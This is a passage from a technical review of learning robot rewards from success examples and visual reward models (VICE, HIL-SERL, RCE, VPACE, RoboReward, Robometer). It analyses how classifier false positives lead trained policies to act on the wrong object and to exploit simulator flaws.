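| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RAQ alone | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE alone | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions to the user | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Practice time | about 1.5 hours | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |

The user answered one question every two to five minutes, labeling less than half a percent of the steps. The fixed classifier never succeeded, and only the combined method solved all three tasks. The ranking of RAQ and VICE in the middle rows is less certain. In simulation, both varied considerably between training runs, so another run on the real robot might have ordered them differently.

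For the cloth, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from a target position. The gripper moved straight to the target and earned the reward, but the cloth did not drape over the box. The learned reward used the camera image, so it could respond to the shape of the cloth.

The VICE-RAQ paper describes around 50 labels per run as still a non-trivial number, and each new task needs its own examples and classifier. Each label also covers only a single image, so it doesn't specify how the goal should be reached.

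### Fixed classifiers return in HIL-SERL

*SERL* lets the designer use either VICE or a classifier trained on hand-picked successes and failures. Its better-known successor, HIL-SERL, uses a classifier trained before practice begins, as in the simple recipe. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL to teach robot arms to insert computer memory, assemble shelves, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower.

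For a typical task, an operator steers the robot by remote control and collects about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, which takes around five minutes. The classifier learns from these images, and the reward is 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. If the classifier produces false positives or false negatives, the operator may collect more examples of those cases. Its accuracy on evaluation data is generally above 95%.

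This accuracy figure is limited evidence that the classifier is reliable, because a classifier that always returned "failure" would be right 83% of the time on a test set with the same mix of images. The 1,200 images correspond to about ten recordings of ten seconds each, or 120 images per attempt. If the classifier labeled 1% of failure images as successes, and its errors were independent, about 70% of failed attempts (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) would contain at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster, so they would affect fewer attempts, but clustered errors give the policy a stable target to exploit.

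The trained policies nevertheless reached a 100% success rate on every task, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation learning from the same amount of human data. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The rest of the system probably explains much of the difference from the earlier experiments with fixed classifiers. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, so the robot has examples of real success before it has to find any itself. On most tasks, an operator watches the robot and takes control when it gets into a bad or unrecoverable state. The classifier's failure images also come from a person attempting the task, and the designers choose and crop the camera views to suit it. These measures make strange states less common in training, but a robot that practised alone would lose part of this protection.

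Luo and colleagues also had to define each success precisely. The memory card has to be fully inserted without engaging the lock, so that the operator can easily reset the task. The USB connector has to be in its slot and released by the gripper. In tasks that involve grasping, they add a small penalty for gripper actions to discourage unnecessary opening and closing, which the success classifier doesn't take into account.

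Later projects have reused the method with few changes. *HACTS* (2025), a system for steering and correcting robots by remote control, trains its classifier on 200 successes and around 1,000 failures at closing a rubbish bin. The images come from a front camera and a wrist camera, and the classifier checks for success at every step. *SLOPE* (2026) follows HIL-SERL's training procedure but has a human operator verify success. This removes the classifier's false positives but requires constant attention from the operator, who is already supervising the robot. Visual reward models, pretrained on many tasks, are meant to avoid both training a new classifier and constant labelling.

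### Updating the classifier during training

A classifier that works when training begins can stop working when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice while a low-cost arm was learning to push candy and, in a separate task, to stow a medicine box. They checked a fixed classifier against the operator's confirmations of success. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on confirmed and unconfirmed images, fell to about 46% for the candy and 40% for the box, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

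Their system keeps training the classifier on these confirmations. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the operator confirms success or when the classifier's output exceeds 0.95 for two images in a row. If the classifier made independent errors on 1% of images, requiring two images instead of one would reduce the chance of a false success in a failed 120-image attempt from 70% to about 1%. But if the arm hides the object in one image, it probably hides it in the next one too, so the rule works best against isolated errors.

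An image gets a positive training label only if the operator confirms it as a success. Every other image gets a negative label, even if the classifier has just rewarded the robot for it. Without this restriction, a false positive could enter the training set as a success and make the classifier more confident in its mistake. As in VICE, the restriction also means that some real successes are labeled negative, for example when the classifier detects a success before the operator confirms it.

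Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting bias with a formula:

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image)

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a real success in that image. If q is the same everywhere, the classifier's scores are too low but still rank the images correctly. Suppose, however, that the operator confirms 80% of successes when the mug is in plain view and 20% when the arm partly hides it. An open view with a 50% chance of success then gets a score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A partly hidden view with a 90% chance gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the better state has the lower score.

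Several safeguards limit sudden changes in the reward. A retrained classifier is used only if its balanced accuracy exceeds 92% on a held-out quarter of the data. The current classifier's weights then move only a tenth of the way toward the new ones. Rewards already in the replay buffer stay unchanged, which gives the policy a stable record but also preserves any false rewards from before the update.

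With updating, the classifier's agreement with the operator's confirmations recovered after each change of scene and ended at about 96% for the candy. For the box, it dropped to about 65% after one change and ended at about 91%. These figures come from one training run per task. They use the same kind of labels as in training, partly on the same images, so they measure how well the classifier reproduces the operator's confirmations. If the classifier detects a success that the operator did not confirm, it counts as an error.

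The robot's success rates are more informative. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of attempts with the candy and 73% with the box. Without the updating classifier, the rates were 70% and 47%. Each figure comes from a single selected policy, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

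## Learning from success examples without a reward function, in RCE

VICE trains a classifier on success examples and then runs a separate learning algorithm on the classifier's output. Recursive classification of examples (RCE), which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2021, merges the two steps by training a classifier to predict whether the task will be complete later. The policy chooses the actions that this classifier scores highest.

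They call the underlying problem *example-based control*. The robot has a set of success examples and a set of recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and the next state. If e = 1 means that the task is complete, the robot has to maximise

p(future success) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ p(eₜ = 1), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

RCE extends the occupancy objective from one goal state to every state that solves the task. If the robot knew p(e = 1 | s), the probability that a state solves the task, it could use that probability as an ordinary reward, but it has only examples of successful states.

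### A classifier trained on its own predictions

The classifier C(s, a) compares the state-action pairs that lead to success with all recorded pairs. Eysenbach and colleagues weight the two groups so that the odds of a perfect classifier equal the probability of future success:

C / (1 − C) = p(future success | s, a)

An output of 0.2 therefore means a 25% chance, and an output of 0.5 means certainty.

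The user supplies only examples of success, so the robot has no set of state-action pairs known to lead there. RCE uses the classifier's own predictions instead. It labels each success example 1, gives it a weight of 1 − γ, and uses the current policy to supply the missing action. It labels each recorded transition γw / (1 + γw) and gives it a weight of 1 + γw, where w is the classifier's odds at the next step.

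Suppose γ = 0.9 and the arm lowers a mug toward a coaster. At the new height the classifier outputs 0.2, so w = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and γw = 0.225. The label for the old height is then 0.225 / 1.225 ≈ 0.18. If no success example resembles the old height, training moves the classifier's output there toward 0.18. That output corresponds to odds of 0.225, which is γ times the odds at the new height, so the predicted chance of success shrinks by a factor of γ for each step back.

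Now suppose the state does appear among the examples. It makes up 2% of them and 4% of the recorded states. The examples contribute a weight of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 toward success. The transitions contribute 0.04 × 0.225 = 0.009 toward success and 0.04 toward failure. The best-fitting odds are (0.002 + 0.009) / 0.04 = 0.275, which can also be written as

0.1 × (0.02 / 0.04) + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.05 + 0.225

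This has the form of the Bellman equation, with the classifier's odds as the value. The reward is (1 − γ) times the ratio of the state's share of the examples to its share of the recorded states. RCE doesn't need to compute this reward separately, because it comes from how often the state appears with the label 1.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of shares equals p(e = 1 | s) / p(e = 1) if the user visited each state as often as it appears in the recordings. Dividing by p(e = 1) scales every value by the same constant, so it doesn't change which action is best. But the odds are then no longer probabilities, and Eysenbach and colleagues report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well. They tried limiting the classifier's output to 0.5, the highest value it could take if the odds were true probabilities, and performance didn't noticeably change.

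The classifier's estimates provably converge if it is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. The working version of RCE averages the label above with a second one based on the classifier's odds ten steps ahead, which turned out to matter a lot.

### The two shelves

This derivation's doubtful part is its assumption about which states the user visited. Suppose the user puts dishes away on an upper and a lower shelf, and half of all attempts succeed. Of the success examples, 80% show the upper shelf and 20% the lower one. As with the mug at the centre and rim of the coaster, the estimated probability of success for each shelf depends on how often the user tried it. By Bayes' rule, this probability is the shelf's share of the examples times 0.5, divided by its share of the attempts.

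| Assumed attempts, upper and lower | Estimate for the upper shelf | Estimate for the lower shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% and 80% | 2.0 | 0.125 |

The same examples could arise if the two shelves were equally good or if the upper shelf were four times as reliable. The robot's transitions don't show which is true, because they record what the robot did and not what the person tried.

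RCE assumes that the person's attempts were spread over the states in the same way as the robot's recordings. The bottom row shows what happens if the robot has mostly worked near the lower shelf. A probability of 2.0 is impossible, so the assumption must be false, but the algorithm would still use the number as a reward and value the upper shelf 16 times as highly as the lower one. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person usually puts things away at eye level while the robot mostly handles the shelf near the floor. RCE would then rate higher shelves as more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for the robot to reach. They add that earlier methods, including VICE, make the same assumption without stating it, and that RCE succeeded in their experiments even where the assumption did not hold.

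Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, also apply the assumption in reverse. Any set of examples a user puts together, however arbitrarily, implicitly defines a reward function in which states that occur more often in the set earn more reward. A user who uploads the same photograph twice doubles its reward relative to the others, probably without meaning to.

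### Planning for the worst case

Eysenbach and colleagues also consider a version called *robust example-based control*, which assumes nothing about the user's attempts. An imaginary adversary chooses the attempt frequencies that minimize the policy's estimated success, and the policy is trained to maximize this minimum.

They solve the adversary's problem exactly. It gives each state a frequency proportional to √(p_policy × p_examples), where p_policy is how often the policy visits the state and p_examples is the state's share of the examples. The worst-case success is then

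p(e = 1) × (Σ √(p_policy × p_examples))²

For the two shelves, with p(e = 1) = 0.5, this gives the following results.

| Policy's use of the upper and lower shelf | Attempts the adversary assumes | Worst-case success | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | nearly all on the upper shelf | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 50% and 50% | 67% and 33% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0 |

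If the robot uses only the upper shelf, the adversary assumes that the person tried that shelf so often that its many successes amount to a low success rate. The robot does best by dividing the dishes between the shelves in the same proportions as in the examples.

The last column measures how far the policy is from those proportions. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

H² = Σ (√p_policy − √p_examples)²

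Each distribution sums to 1, so multiplying out the square gives H² = 2 − 2 Σ √(p_policy × p_examples). The sum in the formula for worst-case success is therefore 1 − H²/2. Maximising the worst case then means minimising H², which makes the policy match the examples as closely as it can.

Matching protects the robot against bad examples. If all the lower-shelf examples are mislabelled, the robot in the bottom row still puts 80% of the dishes in the right place, and if the upper-shelf examples are the bad ones, it still gets 20% right. As in VICE, the drawback is that the robot copies proportions the user may not care about.

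The standard form of RCE may already behave roughly this way when it keeps collecting new data, because the reward for a shelf falls as the robot uses it more. In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, RCE trained on a fixed set of transitions went straight to the nearer group. When it periodically collected new transitions with its current policy, it learned to visit both. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that further rounds of RCE would not change a policy that matches the examples perfectly, but they call this result quite weak. It requires the robot to spend every step in success states, and it doesn't show that training will reach such a policy.

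### Drawers, bins and a hammer

The RCE experiments used seven simulated tasks. In five of them, a Sawyer arm opens a drawer, pushes a puck, lifts an object, closes a box or moves an object from one bin to another. In the other two, a human-like hand opens a door or picks up a hammer and knocks a nail into a board. Each task came with 200 success examples. Performance was measured by the task's own return, such as how far the drawer had moved, which none of the methods received during training.

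The baselines received the same examples and included VICE and DAC, a similar but more sample-efficient method. ORIL and PURL also learn a reward function, though they were designed for full demonstrations. SQIL gives every success example a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, instead of learning a reward function.

RCE did best on all seven tasks. None of the baselines made progress on hammering or bin picking, and SQIL, the strongest of them, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. All the baselines could solve a simple reaching task, so programming errors probably didn't cause their failures. The bin-picking result deserves slightly less weight because RCE did much better there after a change to how it combines two classifiers, a change the other tasks didn't need.

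Besides the finished task, the examples also showed where the robot's hand should end up, though not how it should get there. In the drawer examples, the gripper was touching the handle. The hammer examples came from the last 50 observations of recorded human demonstrations.

On some tasks, RCE performed about as well with fewer than 200 examples: 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for the drawer. It failed when the examples were states from anywhere in an expert's demonstration, probably because states in which the task was only half done were then also labelled 1.

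Eysenbach and colleagues first tried to adapt a goal-conditioned method to the problem. On the pushing task, the adapted method averaged a return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE.

### Success states the robot cannot copy

Three further tasks used camera images. In one, the arm had to reach a puck in a random position. In another, the object's size changed between attempts, so the robot could not recreate any success image exactly. RCE learned both tasks faster than the baselines. A single goal photograph would have shown an object of the wrong size, but the examples let the robot learn that only the gripper's position relative to the object mattered.

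The third task was to clear an object off a table. The experimenters made the success examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene and placing the gripper at random. Only RCE made progress. The object counted as cleared once it was far enough to one side to be out of sight, so pushing a mug off the edge could earn the same score as putting it away.

RCE and all the baselines failed on image versions of the original seven tasks. The successful image experiments used an encoder with random, untrained weights, because training the encoder did not improve results and took much longer.

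### Learning from old recordings

RCE usually gathers new experience as it trains. Hatch and colleagues developed LAEO for robots that have only a fixed set of recordings. LAEO learns a contrastive score for how likely each state is to follow an action, then averages the exponential of this score over the success examples. If an action makes one example state three times as likely as usual and another only half as likely, its value is proportional to (3 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.75.

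LAEO matched or beat ORIL and PURL on each of six simulated tasks, using recordings in which 45% to 50% of attempts succeeded. When a robot had to push a block using camera images, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while ORIL got worse as the number of examples fell. In a version where the gripper hid the block from the camera, LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and ORIL in 33.9%.

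Part of the explanation is that LAEO learns how the world behaves from thousands of recordings and uses the examples only to select an outcome. One example may be enough to identify a block's destination, but it would not show that a second destination is equally acceptable. LAEO also estimates what will happen if the robot keeps acting as it did in the recordings, so it improves on the recorded behaviour but may not find the best policy.

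### Values higher than success

Success examples give a robot little help with exploration. A picture of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long series of movements needed to load it. To help with this, *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds examples of simpler tasks: reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each task has its own policy, and a scheduler switches between them during an attempt. A robot learning to stack blocks might reach, lift, try to stack and then release. All the policies learn from the shared recordings, and after training the robot uses only the policy for the main task.

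This produced more varied experience, but it also introduced a new error, which was that the system overrated some states. The system used SQIL's simple rewards and estimated the value of each action from the predicted value of the next state. If that prediction was too high, the error spread to earlier states, and nothing kept the estimates below the value of actual success. In the block tasks, some of the overrated states showed the gripper holding both blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong block. The robot went to these states instead of completing the task. A false positive from a success classifier would have the same effect, although this system has no such classifier.

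Ablett and colleagues fix this with a penalty on values outside the possible range:

penalty = λ × [max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)²]

Q_max is the average value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest value that the rewards allow. In their set-up, values could range from −10 to 10, and λ was 10. Suppose the success examples have an average value of 6. If holding both blocks has a value of 8, the penalty is 10 × 2² = 40, and training pushes that value down. A state with a value of 5 gets no penalty. RCE wouldn't benefit from this correction because its label for an ordinary transition is always below 1, the label of a success example.

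The combined method, VPACE, succeeded more consistently than the baselines across 19 simulated tasks. Without the penalty, its performance on the harder block tasks got worse as training continued, but the penalty made little difference on the simpler arm tasks.

On a physical Franka arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, with 50 examples for each task. SQIL alone learned neither. Collecting all the examples, including those for the simpler tasks, took less than a minute. The robot received numerical positions, partly from a printed marker on the drawer or door, so these results don't show that the method works from ordinary photographs.

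In simulation, the true sparse reward never led to success on the two hardest block tasks, even with the same simpler tasks and a value penalty. Adding states from full expert demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance. Ablett and colleagues suspect that the robot earned the same reward for an intermediate state as for the finished task, which weakened the incentive to finish.

All the example sets in the VPACE experiments contained roughly one kind of final arrangement, so the experiments don't show whether VPACE would cope with several distinct kinds, such as dishes on two different shelves.

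### The hammer results reconsidered

Ablett and colleagues also looked at how the simulated hand solved the original door and hammer tasks. VPACE and several baselines earned high returns, but the learned policies exploited flaws in the simulator. One struck the door handle without grasping it, and another threw the hammer at the nail. The researchers write that such movements would almost certainly damage a real environment.

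Success examples don't specify the means, so an example that shows the nail in the board doesn't rule out throwing the hammer. Ablett and colleagues examined their own policies, so their observation doesn't establish that RCE's hand threw the hammer too. But it does mean that a high return on this task, the measure used in the RCE experiments, is poor evidence of acceptable hammering. They built new versions that limit how far each action can move the hand from its current position. With the same success examples, the resulting policies were more skilful.

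Ablett and colleagues also re-examined RCE's advantage over SQIL. RCE had used the ten-step labels and its SQIL baseline had not, as Eysenbach and colleagues mention in their appendix. When Ablett and colleagues added the ten-step labels to that baseline, using the original code, the two methods performed almost identically. A version of SQIL closer to the original design did better than both on average. Learning without a separate reward model still looks useful, but these results give little reason to think that RCE's labels are better than SQIL's simpler ones.

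### Pass-or-fail endings in 2026

The 2026 survey *Physical AI* describes several ways to fit rewards to examples, including VICE, HIL-SERL and RoboReward, all of which produce an explicit reward. Other recent projects predict future success, as RCE does, but learn from attempts that are labeled pass or fail at the end.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish the steps of successful attempts from those of failed ones. They add its output to the ordinary reward for success:

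reward = outcome + λ × log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures)

If a movement is three times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.1. The method caps the size of this logarithm and adds it to the reward. When each action always has the same result, a policy that maximises the new reward provably also maximises success. The added term made fine-tuning a large pretrained robot policy about twice as fast. However, among routes that all succeed, it gives more reward to movements typical of earlier successes, so a robot could earn extra reward for swinging a mug past someone's face if those successes involved doing so.

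*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) comes closer to RCE's recursion. It trains a model to estimate the probability of eventual success at each step. The training target is the model's own estimate at the next step, except at the final step, where it is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The estimated probability then serves as a reward during the attempt.

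Judging each whole attempt a success or failure removes the ambiguity about the two shelves, because it counts failures too. If the robot succeeds in 80 of 160 attempts on the upper shelf and 20 of 40 on the lower one, the success rate is 50% for both, though the success examples alone would still show a split of 80 to 20. But someone or something has to judge all 200 attempts, whereas a user of RCE supplies the examples once, before training begins.

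## Visual reward models that reward acting on the wrong object

The success classifiers in HIL-SERL need about 1,200 labelled images for every new task. A visual reward model is meant to remove the need for this labelling. Its developers train it once on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and it then scores an execution from camera images and a written instruction. For the mug task, the user only has to type "put the mug on the coaster". The model has to identify the relevant object from that sentence, often in a room its developers never saw.

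### From one classifier per task to one model for many

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du et al., 2023) presented an early model of this kind, SuccessVQA. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. SuccessVQA detects success by answering a question about what the camera recorded, so the user can change the task by changing the question.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers, and compares them on availability and credibility. Availability is high when a verdict takes few resources to produce, comes early in an attempt and can be repeated often. Credibility is how much the user can infer about the task from a high score. A person watching the robot gives credible verdicts but can't give many of them. A learned model can score every moment of every attempt with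 few resources, but its verdicts are only as good as its ability to generalise beyond its training data. Across the surveyed methods, credibility falls as availability rises.

Two general models from 2026, RoboReward and Robometer, are at the available end of this range.

### RoboReward and the shortage of failures

RoboReward takes an instruction and a video of a whole attempt, and scores the final result from 1 to 5. Its developers chose a progress score after simulation tests in which policies trained on a learned progress score improved almost as fast as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on a learned pass-or-fail reward did significantly worse.

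The main difficulty was finding failures to learn from. Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and the ones that *RoboReward* uses are all successes. *RoboReward* turned some of them into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". This is the reverse of hindsight relabelling, which turns a failure into a success by changing the goal. *RoboReward* also cut successful videos short so that the task was unfinished in the last frame. Another vision-language model checked the new labels and discarded doubtful ones.

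They added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real policies that sometimes failed, bringing the total to 45,072 training examples. They then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model, on these examples.

On 2,831 test examples whose labels a person had checked, the larger version's score was off by an average of 0.665 points. This was the lowest error among 22 models available at the end of 2025, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.691) and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (0.906), which Google DeepMind trained for robotics. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller version's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The larger version's average error also varied by video source, from 0.10 on one robot's recordings to 1.39 on another's.

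A model's average error is a poor guide to which failures it scores highly. Suppose a model scores 95% of attempts correctly, but in the other 5% the robot moves the wrong object, and the model gives each of these attempts the full reward of 5 when it deserves a 1. The model's average error is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, far lower than that of any model in the comparison.

The developers also used RoboReward to train a physical WidowX arm on two tasks. Success at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person supplied the reward. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward, success reached 10% on the towel task and 45% on the drawer task. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

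### Robometer and comparisons between videos

RoboReward needs a score for every training video. When a failed attempt goes well, then badly, then well again, it is hard to decide how much progress the robot had made at each moment. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also training on comparisons. A person or program may not know whether a failed attempt deserves 0.3 or 0.5, but can easily tell that a successful attempt at the same task is better.

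Their training set has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, together with videos of people, simulations and failed attempts. The model, which has 4 billion parameters, produces three outputs:

- the robot's progress at each frame, from 0 to 1
- the probability at each frame that the task is complete
- when it receives two videos, which of them does the task better

For an expert demonstration, the progress label rises with time, so the fourth of eight frames is labeled 0.5. For failed attempts, the model learns mostly from comparisons. Liang and colleagues create more failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so the robot seems to undo its own work. They also pair a video with an instruction from a different task. That video is ranked lower in the comparison and gets a progress label of 0 throughout, which is meant to teach the model that doing the wrong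 task well should get no reward.

Robometer was tested on 976 new recordings collected at three institutions. On successful attempts, its predicted progress had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. A high score on this measure is easy to get, because a clock that ignored the video would score 1. It is harder to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On this test, Robometer had a Kendall correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two versions of RoboReward. Without ties, 0.64 would mean that Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order.

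It did even better at telling tasks apart, picking the right video 97.6% of the time when given an instruction and two videos of different tasks. But videos of different tasks often differ in the movement, the objects and the whole scene, so a model can get most of these comparisons right without learning which of two similar objects an instruction refers to.

### The developers' own accounts of false positives

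Both groups of developers describe failures that earned a high reward. *RoboReward* gives examples of attempts scored by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one, the robot had to pull out a drawer but slipped to the right of the handle, and the model gave it 5 out of 5 even though the drawer stayed closed. Another attempt got a 5 while the toy monkey was still hanging in the gripper above the towel. An attempt in which the robot did open the drawer got only a 2.

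When the researchers asked the model to describe the first video, it named the objects correctly but described fingers closing around the handle and a pull that the video doesn't clearly show. It seems to have filled in how such a movement usually goes. The *RoboReward* paper acknowledges that its own model also makes such errors, and that they help explain why human rewards still work better.

Liang and colleagues found a different kind of false positive when they used RoboReward to train a robot to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave a score of 5 out of 5 when the robot handled another object. It marked 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of them were failures. Robometer marked 18 attempts as successes, all correctly. In a second task, RoboReward counted corn that had fallen near the pot as being in the pot, and the policy learned to drop the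 corn in various parts of the rack.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward. Its developers designed it to score finished attempts, but here its score also decided when an attempt was finished, so one mistaken 5 was enough to end an attempt as a success. On the bowl task, the policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, and to 85% with Robometer. Someone who saw only the rise to 55% might have concluded that RoboReward's scores were basically sound.

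### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of HIL-SERL, found in *CRITICHACK* that Robometer has the same weakness. In simulation, they instructed a robot arm to "open the middle drawer" of a chest whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer didn't, and the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measured both distances, so these counts don't depend on the reward model.

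The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained it on 5,040 attempts, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. As a control, they trained the same initial policy with a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer was open. The table gives the change in percentage points on 512 test attempts per policy, averaged over three to five training runs. The last column includes successful attempts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer.

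| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The margins of error are between three and five points, so the 1.6-point change with the ground-truth reward is compatible with no change. With Robometer, both success and wrong-object failures rose in all five runs. Both conditions used the same initial policy, drawers and learning algorithm, so the difference comes from the reward.

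The developers' recipe bases the reward on Robometer's estimate of progress and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of attempts at the drawer task, 89% of failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second arrangement of the drawers and a different initial policy, which had already received some training on both reward models. They compared each test attempt before and after training. Over five runs, of the attempts that had first failed in some way other than acting on the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy had therefore mostly been failing to open any drawer, and it learned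 to open both rather than giving up successes to open the wrong one.

They also ran the policies from simulation on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies could be as small as 4 points or as large as 25. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the bad behavior carries over to a real robot, but not what would happen if a robot trained on Robometer's scores in a real room.

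### How a good accuracy figure hid the problem

Wan and colleagues find that researchers validate a verifier with three kinds of evidence: its agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy trained on it, and its behaviour under a search for inputs that it scores wrongly. The main results for RoboReward and Robometer are of the first two kinds. In the drawer experiment, Robometer would have passed both tests, because it separated successes from failures well and the policy's success rate went up.

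Luo and colleagues measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When they compared the successes only with the wrong-object failures, it was 0.539.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise. The AUROC against these others was 0.914, so the average is

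(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.092 + 0.759 = 0.850

Only the small first term depends on wrong-object failures. If Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, that term would have been 0 and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the second arrangement of the drawers, where the AUROC over all recorded attempts was 0.372 against wrong-object failures, worse than chance, but 0.813 overall. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts there, 13 were wrong-object failures.

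The cause appears to be that Robometer's scores reflect the instruction to open a drawer but not which drawer it names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. For the same reason, scoring each attempt under both instructions and subtracting one score from the other did not fix the problem. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

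### Which outcomes training makes more common

Robometer gave wrong-object failures a slightly lower average score than successes, 0.61 compared with 0.64. One might expect training to favour the successes and gradually eliminate the rest. Luo and colleagues explain why it doesn't with a known result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Suppose the policy π has to maximise

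E[r(τ)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ is a whole attempt, r(τ) is its reward, π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

This is called an exponential tilt. It multiplies each attempt's original probability by a weight that grows with the attempt's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a stronger tilt.

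The table applies the formula to the drawer task, using the initial policy's shares and average scores and setting 1/β = 2. It assumes that all attempts of one kind have the same score. The average score over all attempts was 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(2 × score) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
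| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The products in the fifth column add up to 2.08, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. After training, the measured shares of successes and wrong-object failures were about 27% and 25%. These are close to the calculated shares partly by luck, since the value of 2 is only an illustration, real scores vary within each kind, and fine-tuning can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

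For a weak tilt, exp(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, and the new share of an outcome is roughly

old share × [1 + (its average score − the overall average score)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Wrong-object failures average 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall, so they become more common. This happens even if successes score higher, because wrong-object failures mostly replace attempts in which the robot achieved nothing.

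To solve the problem, a reward model therefore has to give wrong-object failures lower scores, not just recognise success better. If Robometer had given every success a perfect score of 1 and changed nothing else, the same calculation would give 46% successes, but wrong-object failures would still grow from 14% to 17%.

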